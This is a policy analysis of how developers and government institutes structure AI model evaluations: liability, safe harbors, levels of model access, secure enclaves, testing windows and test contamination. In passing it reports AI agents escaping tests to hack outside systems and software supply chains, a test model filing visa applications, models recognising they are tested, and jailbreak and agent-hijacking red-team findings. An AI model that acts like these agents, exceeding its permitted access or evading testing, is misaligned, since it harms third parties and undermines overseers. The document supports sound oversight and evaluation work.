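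It is hard to say who should pay in such a case. The institute chose the network settings, but the developer built the model and knew most about how it behaves. A specialist firm may also be involved. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems after Irregular, a third-party firm, misconfigured a cyber test and accidentally gave the model internet access.

The most workable rule is probably to make each party responsible for what it controls. The evaluator would pay for damage caused by a badly configured environment, and the developer for damage caused by dangerous behaviour that it knew about and didn't disclose. For damage that neither could have foreseen, they can agree on a fixed split or take out insurance. An American agency such as CAISI can't offer its partner an unlimited indemnity, because the Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies to commit money that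 Congress hasn't appropriated.

Such a clause binds only the partners. GitHub and the software maintainers never signed AISI's agreements, so those agreements can't take away their right to complain or sue. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs allege a violation of the state's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. If they win, evaluators will have to treat an agent's unexpected behaviour much more like their own conduct.

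The agreement should also settle who tells the victims of an incident, and how soon. One of Anthropic's testing models submitted 19 US visa applications in August 2026 and one in May, through a public form on the State Department's website. Anthropic informed the department on 8 October, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Officials had processed none of the applications, but if a model did something more harmful, a delay of months could make the damage worse. A deadline of a day or two after discovery seems reasonable, with a duty to keep logs so that discovery doesn't take months.

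### Protection for good-faith testers

Testers can also get into legal trouble even when nothing goes wrong. They may have to break a developer's terms of use to test a safeguard, and security testing can look much like a criminal attack. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A developer can solve most of this problem for its own systems by giving testers permission, but that permission doesn't give them the right to enter anyone else's systems.

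In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to find or fix a flaw and in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, because bias isn't obviously a security flaw. The UK Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990 without any defence for good-faith research.

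By contrast, the June 2026 executive order makes prosecuting AI-assisted hacking a priority for the Attorney General. Latham & Watkins advises companies to keep audit logs and limit what their AI agents may access. This advice also suits evaluators, who deliberately give agents hacking tasks.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise independent researchers not to take legal action over good-faith research, and not to close their accounts because of it. The second promise is easy to forget, but without it an automated filter that detects hundreds of requests for malware could lock a tester out mid-study. A joint evaluation agreement can include both promises and extend them to individual employees and subcontractors, who might otherwise have no protection. In return, the testers would stay within the agreed scope,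 report flaws privately first, and stop if they come across personal data.

### The American arrangement under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary route for testing models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, lead the work. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. The arrangement works as follows:

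1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model that it is still building meets this definition.
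4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

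The order also contains a disclaimer. Nothing in this part of it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Latham & Watkins point out that the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. An earlier draft, which Trump decided not to sign, would have allowed access up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. It isn't clear how much testing time the change removed, since the two periods end at different points. Thirty days is short if it has to include repairs. If testers need three weeks to find a serious flaw, the developer has nine days to fix it before the first partners get the model.

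The White House met its 1 August deadline for the detailed framework, and officials went through it with a group of companies on 4 August. The main account of its contents is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, detailed logs record who uses them, and the company's employees have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

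Testing a nearly finished model gives a realistic picture of what customers will get. But by then the developer has announced dates, signed contracts and spent most of its budget, so it will be less willing to make large changes. An agreement could provide for a short early check and a longer one near release.

The White House has kept the framework private. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and an official said that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the administration had not released it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as still unpublished and asked which models it covered and who had access.

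Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to justify, because a developer who knew it could train a model to stay just under the threshold, and an attacker could learn what the NSA worries about. These reasons don't apply to the confidentiality terms or the procedure for choosing trusted partners. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. The signatories came from across the political spectrum, from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

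### The case for voluntary agreements and the case for binding rules

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to how fast the technology changes. Duball reports that in September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said advances in AI had made an earlier House task force's legislative ideas obsolete. Partners in voluntary testing, by contrast, can amend a memorandum in weeks. Voluntary testing also depends on goodwill, which helps testers get better access. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, while a company under compulsion might provide only what its lawyers considered unavoidable. A licensing system could also keep out small developers that can't afford the paperwork.

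The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the American arrangement could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Competition makes developers more likely to decline. A developer that waits up to 30 days for review gives a head start to a rival that skips it, even if both would rather have their models tested. A binding rule removes this disadvantage because it applies to both.

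Some pledges lie between the two. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, but that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The hiring deadline makes it easier to tell if the companies break that promise.

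The American system may also be less voluntary than it looks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the June order as voluntary in form but with significant machinery behind it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In October the White House's AI task force declared that companies had to report and fix security incidents, although Aydogan found no mention of penalties in its statement. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) reports that the visa applications prompted this directive, the task force's first "action". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, speaks of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

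If Thierer is right, companies face much of the pressure of regulation without its main benefit, a published rule they can challenge in court. Congress has several proposals before it, including a bipartisan FRONTIER Act that would give oversight to a civilian agency. The strongest case is probably for a narrow law requiring developers of the most capable models to notify a public body, give it access and report incidents. The choice of tests and the sharing of tools could stay voluntary, since these change fastest and depend most on cooperation.

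### The European Union's powers

The EU has chosen binding rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind the leading chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, part of the AI Act, since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider, usually the developer. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and must state its reasons and a deadline.

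The Commission can also require changes to a model, restrict its sale or have it withdrawn. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if a provider refuses access to its model, so it can't simply decline, as a developer in the US or the UK can.

The European Commission can use these powers to make a developer hand over a model, but not to test every model before release, because it needs a reason to start an evaluation. It may not find one until the model is already in use. The American arrangement can give officials a model earlier, but only if the developer agrees.

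Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to a developer's own testing. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. If an agent based on an unreleased model escaped from a test and hacked another company, the developer could argue that the model was not on the market, and that an escape isn't real-world testing, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose. The Commission could reply that the agent was acting on real networks, whatever the testers intended. Its case would be stronger if the model were a version of one already on sale. Until a court decides, developers would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

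This also affects joint evaluation agreements outside Europe. If a developer sells its model in the EU, the Commission may ask the developer for records of its tests with CAISI or AISI. A confidentiality clause therefore needs an exception for disclosures that the law requires, and should require the developer to warn its partner first where it can.

### When governments disagree, and how agreements end

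A developer's agreements with different governments can prove incompatible. The clearest example is the White House's request in September 2026 that developers hold models back from AISI. Politico reported it first, and other outlets repeated the story on 25 September. One reason for the request was the wish to secure American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter one: "Because they're American companies".

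The security argument has some merit. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in American networks, each additional organisation that holds it slightly raises the risk of a leak. But AISI is one of the most experienced testers of these models, and a delay also postpones the discovery of any flaws it would find. The UK also has its own networks to protect, which is harder if it learns about a model's abilities only at launch.

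Executive Order 14409 may have contributed to the dispute. It provides for the US government to get a model up to 30 days before "other trusted partners", so if AISI counted as a trusted partner, it would get the model after the US government. The order doesn't settle whether AISI counts as one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

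The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The reversal allowed developers to share new models with AISI again, but it may not have settled what the rule was. On 13 October, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

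AISI could not have prevented this with better drafting, because no agreement with a company binds that company's government, but it could have reduced the harm. A developer can promise to tell AISI within two days if another government asks it to withhold a model, and to say how long the delay should last. The two governments can agree separately to test at the same time, or to share urgent findings while one of them waits. The conflict would be harder to manage if the Commission were involved, because a developer that followed a request from Washington might risk a European fine.

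The termination clause should let either side leave a voluntary agreement with, say, 60 days' notice, and suspend access at once after a security breach. When the agreement ends, the evaluator would return or delete the developer's models and confidential documents, and its duty of secrecy would continue. If the evaluator also loses the right to use its results, a developer that expects a bad score has a reason to end the agreement. The agreement should therefore let the evaluator finish any test that has already started, keep its scores and warn other agencies about a serious danger.

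## Giving evaluators access to the models

An agreement may promise an evaluator "access" to a model without specifying what the evaluator can do with it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access and leaves the details open. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They treat access to the model, information about the model and time for testing separately, since a developer can provide plenty of one and little of another.

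More access usually makes the results more reliable, but it also exposes the developer to more risk. It therefore makes sense to base the access requested on the question the evaluator has to answer.

### From the public interface to the weights

Anyone can test a released model through the website or API that customers use. This shows what an ordinary user can get from the model. The developer risks almost nothing, but the findings come too late to influence the release. They are also a poor guide to capability, because safeguards hide some of what the model can do and usage limits may prevent testers from making enough attempts.

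If testers can use an interface to the model before launch, they can do the same work while the developer can still fix the problems they find. The developer's main risks are a leak about an unannounced product and a delay to its launch. The evaluator takes a risk too, because the developer's servers receive every test question in readable form.

A helpful-only model lets testers find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Testers can also measure how well the safeguards work by running the same tasks on the protected version. If the helpful-only model completes 60 of 100 harmful tasks and the protected one completes 5, the safeguards are blocking most of the harmful tasks the model is able to do. But a helpful-only model is dangerous if misused, and even a legitimate test can go wrong, as UK AISI's tests without cyber safeguards did in July 2026. AISI has since described part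 of that incident as an "unsanctioned supply-chain attack" by Mythos 5, an attack through software that other organisations rely on.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some of it from customers. A tester who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused, or held back. The reasoning may also show that the model recognised the test, which Apollo Research said made Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception hard to interpret. Sharing the reasoning is a risk for the developer because a competitor could use leaked reasoning to train its own model. Testers shouldn't rely on the reasoning too heavily, because it may leave out part of how the model reached its answer.

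Testers need to know how the developer designed its safeguards and what its monitoring systems record to find out where the safeguards are weakest. A filter's score for each attempt is especially useful because, unlike a plain refusal, it shows how close the attempt came to succeeding. If these details leaked, they would help attackers find the same weaknesses. An evaluator who works with several developers could also unintentionally pass one developer's know-how to another.

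The deepest access is to the model's internals. Developers can grant part of it by sharing log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000), but could estimate its likelihood directly from the log-probabilities. The drawback is that outsiders can also use log-probabilities to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

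With full access to the internals, testers can observe the model's inner calculations and retrain it however they like. This is the best way to find out whether a model has abilities that it doesn't show in ordinary questioning. It also brings the greatest risk, because someone who steals the weights has the whole model.

It isn't clear how often outside evaluators get full internal access to closed models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet used such access to test a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators do receive weights for some high-stakes tests. They add that this access mostly goes to evaluators with deep ties to the developer, such as those it employs, so the two teams may be counting different people.

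Charnock and colleagues read the EU code as requiring developers to give evaluators at least a helpful-only version of the model, visible reasoning, substantial information about safeguards and 20 business days. For models that are much more capable than their predecessors, they would add log-probabilities and the ability to retrain the model on the tester's own data. They consider this "clearly within reach" for the leading developers. They think full internal access would suit cases where the release decision depends on the result. They concede that others could read the code differently.

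### What OpenAI and Anthropic shared in 2025

The best-documented case of deep access is OpenAI and Anthropic's work with CAISI and AISI, which both companies described on 12 September 2025.

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI:

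- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released;
- helpful-only versions of its models;
- its internal policy on what counts as biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse;
- the ability to have certain protections switched off, so that testers could examine one part of the system at a time.

The teams met about once a week. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and AISI tested them again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product, others to better enforcement of existing rules or further training of the classifiers, which separate harmful content from harmless. OpenAI found AISI's tests of the complete product especially useful because they revealed faults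 in how the company had configured it.

CAISI examined a different danger, that an attacker might take over an AI agent working for someone else. It used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then tested the released version. It found two new flaws that, under certain circumstances, would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

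CAISI's testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and found that they were serious only after further analysis. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) With a little less time, the testers might have reported the two flaws as harmless. The flaws also appear to have been in a product that customers were already using, so longer testing before release might have protected those customers sooner.

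Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers received models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. They could also see the classifiers' scores, the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the exact requests Anthropic prohibits. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases.

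The government testers found weaknesses before and after the models' release. Anthropic could patch some of them individually, but one universal jailbreak revealed a more basic problem, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. A company is unlikely to make such a change a few days before a launch, which is a good reason to let testers work on prototypes.

The parties drew similar lessons. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration can go deeper than a single test before release. Anthropic said that detailed documentation saved testers from "searching blindly for weaknesses", and that expert teams complement public bug bounties, in which a company pays anyone who reports a flaw. The AI Security Institute called the in-depth access "necessary" to its work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited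 the research with "concrete security improvements" but said little about what CAISI learned.

All of these accounts come from the participants, who had an interest in presenting the work as a success. None includes the number of reported flaws that remained open, and there was no comparison team with less access. The fixes are still good evidence that the testing improved the products. AISI also said that the safeguards became substantially stronger, though its statement reached the public through OpenAI. Toward the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal attack and set off many alarms in the process, so OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker before the attack was finished. AISI could continue because OpenAI had turned off account bans for these tests.

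### Sharing a model without handing it over

In most tests the model's weights can stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that testers could even take some measurements of a model's internals through a special interface that shows them the output but doesn't let them copy the model. Keeping the weights with the developer is the cheapest arrangement and should be the default. It is less suitable when the developer fears that testers could reconstruct the model from what they see, or when the evaluator can't let the developer see the questions.

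Testing on the developer's premises solves the first of these problems. The developer can give testers a closed room and accounts that expire automatically, log everything they open, and forbid them to connect their own devices to a wireless network. Banks and drug manufacturers already accept similar inspections. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a longer-term version in which independent evaluators get employee-like access. But the developer could still see a secret test, because it controls the machines.

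#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. An evaluator and a developer can use one to run a secret test on a secret model. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud server. This gives it no special power except the ability to switch the enclave off.
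2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Each party checks it against the software that it expects to find there.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the questions and its own code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code and approves the run. Either may black out secret passages, but these may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
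5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose, tried an early version with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. In place of their secrets, the partners used the old, freely available model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes. The computation took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time on a call reviewing and approving the test. The secrecy was incomplete. Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), and the researcher who ran the test could see the model's architecture.

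The first pilot with real secrets followed in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that studies how to audit AI, tested it with AILuminate prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve and no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. The partners published no scores, so the pilot shows that the method can work but not how safe the model is.

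The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the method is meant to require. Normally the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the secrecy. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model and verified the enclave's signed fingerprint. Google also couldn't run Gemini on open-source code alone, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. The pilot therefore probably protected Google's weights better than the evaluators' questions. An independent cloud provider would remove part of this weakness.

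Another limit is that the pilot used a small model on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many processors working together, and the connections between them could leak information. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required, according to figures from the chip maker Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review take far more time than encryption. CAISI is studying the technique under a research agreement it signed with OpenMined in March 2026, announced in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

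Enclaves work well for a fixed list of questions that the evaluator wants to reuse, such as a held-out test set, but less well for red teaming. AISI's work with OpenAI succeeded because the two teams discussed each failure and changed the system between attempts. In an enclave, the developer can't see the prompts or the answers, so it has to wait for the evaluator to tell it what went wrong.

#### Classified facilities

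Some test questions are too sensitive to put on a commercial cloud, even with encryption. A test of nuclear weapons knowledge, for example, might reveal which details the government considers important. NIST says that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments.

If a test is run in a classified environment, the developer has to trust the government with a copy of its model or run the model at a government-approved site. Engineers without a security clearance can't watch the test, so they may not notice a faulty tool or a poorly chosen setting. It is sensible to prepare everything with harmless questions in an ordinary environment and move only the secret part of the test into the classified one. The developer can't fix flaws it isn't told about, so the testers should also agree beforehand on what they may tell it.

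### What fits into 30 days

Even excellent access has limited use if it lasts only a few days. Suppose an institute gets a new model for 30 days, the longest period in the voluntary American arrangement, and wants to test it as an agent on 300 cyber tasks. It plans 10 attempts at each task, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. If each attempt takes 2 hours, the attempts take 300 × 10 × 2 = 6,000 hours in total, or 120 hours (5 days) with 50 running in parallel.

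That is less comfortable than it sounds, because the main run is only a small part of the work. The table compares a realistic 30-day plan with what the institute could do in 7 days.

| Work | Days in a 30-day window | Days in a 7-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the model and checking the tools | 4 | 2 |
| Elicitation | 7 | 1 |
| Main run | 5 (10 attempts per task) | 2.5 (5 attempts per task) |
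| Reading transcripts and repairing faulty tasks | 4 | 0.5 |
| Rerunning 60 repaired tasks | 1 | 0 |
| Analysis and report | 5 | 1 |
| Time left for the developer to respond | 4 | 0 |

The shorter window probably hurts elicitation most. A trial on 30 tasks takes 12 hours, so testers can run it overnight, read the transcripts the next day and improve the prompts or tools. They can do this seven times in the longer window but only once in the shorter one. More computers won't help much, because testers have to see the results of one trial before planning the next.

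Halving the number of attempts also makes testers more likely to miss abilities. If the model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 65% with 10 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 41% with 5. If 30 of the 300 tasks are like this, testers would expect to discover about 20 of them in the longer window and 12 in the shorter one. An attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed at all 30.

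A week of access can be enough for evaluators to issue a warning. According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, AISI published a warning about Claude Mythos's hacking abilities within a week, although it may have had the model for longer. Reassurance is much harder to justify after a week because there is so little time for elicitation. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU code's 20 business days are about four weeks, close to the 30 days in this example.

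Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing window. Testers who can see log-probabilities need fewer attempts to reach the same precision on some questions. Institutes can also prepare on an earlier model or a prototype, so that they don't spend the first days of the window connecting tools. AISI's work with OpenAI lasted for months partly because the two had not tied it to a single launch.

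#### If the model changes midway

Developers often keep improving a model until shortly before its release. Suppose the institute receives a new version at the end of day 14, three days into the main run. It needs 2 days to check whether its prompts and tools still work and 5 days to repeat the run. Reading, reruns and analysis take as long as before, so it finishes on day 31. The developer has lost its 4 days to respond, and the report is a day late.

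Mixing results from both versions would be worse, because the final score would describe neither version. A faster solution is to use the new version to repeat 60 tasks that the old version has already completed. This takes one day and gives 600 attempts with each version. The standard error of the difference in success rates is at most √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/600), or about 2.9 percentage points, so the testers would notice a change of about 6 points on these tasks. If they find no such change, they can keep the old results and state which version produced them. However, they could easily miss a new behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

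Testers need a reliable way to identify a model so they can tell whether it has changed. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. The developer would then have to wait at least 10 days, and possibly up to 90 later on, before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The hash would be useful even without the waiting period, because an auditor could use it to check whether the released model is the one that was tested. It wouldn't reveal changes to the filters or instructions around the model, so the developer should record those separately.

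### Signs of inadequate access

Evaluators can often tell during a test that their access is too limited for the conclusion they want to draw. The following signs should make them ask for more, or at least narrow their claims:

- **Refusals account for many of the failures.** For a test of capability, the testers should ask for a helpful-only version.
- **Scores are still rising when time runs out.** If the last change to the prompts or tools improved the result noticeably, the next one might do so too.
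- **Usage limits determine the size of the test.** In the example above, a limit of 10 parallel attempts would stretch the main run from 5 days to 25.
- **The developer's filters block or ban the testers.** This says something about the filters, but it prevents the testers from examining what lies behind them.
- **The developer gets higher scores in its own tests and won't explain how.** The cause could be better tools, more attempts or a different version of the model. If the company can't share its full results, it can at least confirm whether they contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR, a non-profit evaluator.
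- **Nobody can say which version the testers used.** Their findings may then not apply to the model that customers receive.
- **Findings arrive after the developer has made its decision.** The test may still help the next model, but it can't have informed this release.

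## Sharing test data, tools and staff

Testers with good access to a model also need test questions, software to run them, and colleagues who can interpret the answers. The partners can share all of these, but they should think carefully about what they share, especially test questions, because nobody can reliably remove a question's influence from a model that has trained on it. Access to a model is easier to withdraw, since the developer can quickly close an evaluator's account.

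### Why test questions wear out

An evaluator who asks a model 1,000 chemistry questions wants to estimate how it would do on the many thousands of similar questions that users might ask. If the model has trained on those 1,000, which researchers call contamination, its score mostly reflects memory. Contamination can happen without cheating, since developers train on vast amounts of text from the internet and people post test questions there. Some test writers add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the file and remove it before training. This helps only if developers search for the string and nobody has copied the questions without it.

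Contamination makes a model look more capable in capability tests and safer in safeguard tests. The second error is probably worse, because a model could learn to refuse the exact requests in the test but still comply with slightly reworded ones.

A held-out test set reduces the problem and lets the evaluator measure it. Suppose an evaluator writes 2,000 equally difficult questions, publishes half and keeps the rest secret. A model answers 82% of the public questions correctly and 70% of the secret ones. The standard error of the difference is about 1.9 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the model has memorised a share m of the public questions and does as well on the rest as on the secret ones, then m + 0.70 × (1 − m) = 0.82, which gives m = 0.4. The model has probably memorised about 400 of the 1,000 public questions.

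Secret questions don't stay secret forever either, since most tests send them to the developer's servers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company gave outside testers "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it didn't store what they sent. The testers had to trust that promise, unless they could use something like a secure enclave.

Evaluators can also rotate the questions. If they replace 250 out of 1,000 each year, a leak does limited damage, and they can use the other 750 to compare scores between years. But rotation requires writing new questions, and it can also distort the total score. If the new questions are 8 points harder on average, the total falls by 2 points even though the model hasn't changed. Evaluators can correct for this by running an older model on the new questions too.

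CAISI compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks and PortBench, a private internal test of translating software tools between programming languages, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Outsiders can repeat the tests on the public benchmarks. A model that scores much lower on PortBench than its public results suggest deserves a closer look.

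### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

A laboratory may not want to give its data to a developer, and a developer won't give its model to every laboratory that asks. A neutral custodian can hold both. NIST (2026) announced such a service on 27 July, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which works as follows:

1. A data provider submits an original dataset that others can't access, together with a meaningful task to perform on it.
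2. A model provider submits a model that works with NIST's programming interface.
3. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and scores all models in the same way.
4. The data provider gets careful measurements of leading models on its own task. The model provider learns how its model performs and how it compares with others.

Participation is voluntary, and anyone who accepts the rules can apply. The first three tasks use models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A genomics laboratory could therefore learn which model interprets its images best without running its own test or publishing the images.

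It is too early to say how well this works. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) said that AITE was starting with three tests and results from a single model, so models could not yet be compared. NIST plans four phases and hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually. In the early phases it will choose datasets by how easy they are to integrate and how much impact they are likely to have, so an important dataset that is difficult to integrate may have to wait. Models will be tested on a first-come, first-served basis.

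In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret. However, the road map lists security strong enough for the government's own controlled unclassified information as one of the aims for the finished programme. An agency with such data should therefore ask what protection exists now, and whether its data leaves NIST's machines during a test.

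NIST will publish a leaderboard with each model's name, scores and their uncertainty. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, it will also identify the organisations that submitted the models. This is useful for buyers, but a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part, so the leaderboard may make the field as a whole look better than it is. NIST also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

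### Tests that draw on secret knowledge

AITE withholds test data from developers mainly so that scores stay valid. The reason is stronger for weapons, because a good question about a pathogen or a warhead may itself reveal something dangerous. Experts can still use their knowledge to shape the test by choosing which steps of building a weapon to ask about, writing a harmless task that needs the same skills, or grading the answers themselves and telling the developer only how serious the result is.

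The TRAINS Taskforce gives CAISI access to people with this knowledge. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in tests of developers' models and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes the taskforce as designed for rapid response, notes that it hasn't disclosed its benchmarks, and argues that the free market would produce better tests than the government. This is plausible for tests of coding or mathematics, but private firms can't easily write tests based on intelligence they aren't allowed to read.

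The clearest public example concerns nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, described a classifier they had built together to detect harmful conversations about nuclear topics. The agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors, after checking that it could share the list. It didn't share any weapon designs. Anthropic used the list to generate artificial conversations, and in early tests the classifier labeled about 96% of them correctly. The classifier is a safeguard, but the same method could produce a test. The method's weakness is that the company can't check whether the list is complete, because only the agency knows what it left out.

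Biology relies more on private specialists. According to the reference page *SecureBio*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped to create tests for Claude Mythos Preview. One set, written with Deloitte and Signature Science, covers the whole process of acquiring a complex pathogen. Another tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that form a dangerous virus but get past screening by companies that sell DNA. These tests did not require classified information, but Anthropic has little reason to publish the questions because they would help attackers as well as other evaluators.

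The less detail experts pass on, the harder it is for the developer to fix the problem. A warning that "the model gives serious help with one stage of production" is useful, but an engineer would want to know which stage. One option is to give a few of the developer's employees security clearance to see the details. *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), recommends that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI companies and adapt personnel vetting to sensitive AI work. Their panel of more than 20 leaders and experts ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports second among priorities in AI security, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI assets.

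### Personal and customer data

Real medical letters and customer complaints make good test cases because they contain misspellings, omissions and odd requests that a test writer wouldn't invent. But they also contain private information, and removing names often isn't enough to protect it, since a patient's age, village and rare disease may together identify them. Under European and British data protection law, records in which names have been replaced with codes generally remain personal data for anyone who can still work out whom they describe.

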